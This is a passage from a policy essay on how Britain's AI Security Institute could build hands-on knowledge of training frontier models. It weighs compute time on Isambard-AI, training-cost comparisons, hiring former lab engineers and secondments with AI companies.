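| OLMo 3 | 32 billion | 1.4 million | $2.75 million | 11 days |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 6 million | $12 million | 46 days |
| Grok 4 | Not published | 245 million | $490 million | More than 5 years |

No single project will get all of Isambard-AI. Its users include Prima Mente, a company that trains biological models to study Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, and Doubleword, which runs AI models cheaply for customers. But if AISI had 5% of the machine for a year, it could train one model the size of OLMo 3 and about 45 the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. That would be a serious research programme, and at $2 a chip-hour it would cost less than $5 million, about 5% of AISI's budget.

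The Lumen Sovereign project will test how capable a model the machine can train. Cosine calls Lumen Sovereign a frontier model. To train it from scratch on 5,400 chips, Cosine would need either a very long time or much better methods than xAI had in 2025. Starting from another company's open-weight model would be quicker but would leave Britain dependent on how that company had trained it.

### Hiring and borrowing people

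A government can also get tacit knowledge by hiring people who already have it. AISI employs former OpenAI and Google staff, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team, where she worked on safety standards and regulation, according to The AI Summit London's *Jade Leung*.

What a recruit can teach depends on her previous job. Someone from a governance team knows how a company makes decisions and what it writes down, but she may never have rescued a failing training run. An institute that wants that skill has to hire from the teams that train models, and their staff are expensive. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, more than AISI spends in a year. Meta said he was exaggerating, and most engineers cost far less.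 Hiring twenty at £300,000 a year each would cost £6 million a year, or 9% of AISI's budget.

Former employees can't reveal their old company's secrets, but they can use their judgement. A researcher who has seen ten training runs will notice when a company's explanation of another sounds odd, and can say so. This knowledge goes out of date quickly: someone who left OpenAI in 2023 missed most of the shift towards reinforcement learning. MacKenzie and Spinardi worried about weapons designers retiring without successors. An AI institute would have the same worry about people who hadn't trained models for two or three years, so it would need a steady flow of recruits, or research of its own to keep them in practice.

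Secondment, in which an employee works temporarily for another organisation, could provide that flow. Company engineers could spend a year at AISI, though they would have to stay out of tests of their employer's and its rivals' models. Officials could join a company's training team. Collins found that scientists usually needed prolonged contact with someone who had built the laser, so six months working beside that team would probably teach an official more than any report.

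Companies have little reason to offer this unless governments ask. *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), a paper from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, describes Britain's partnerships with technology companies as access agreements that do little to build domestic capability, and recommends designing them around the transfer of knowledge. Google DeepMind moved a little in this direction in December 2025, when it agreed to do joint safety research with AISI and to share proprietary models, data and ideas. Neither the company nor the government has announced that any British official will join the teams that train the models.
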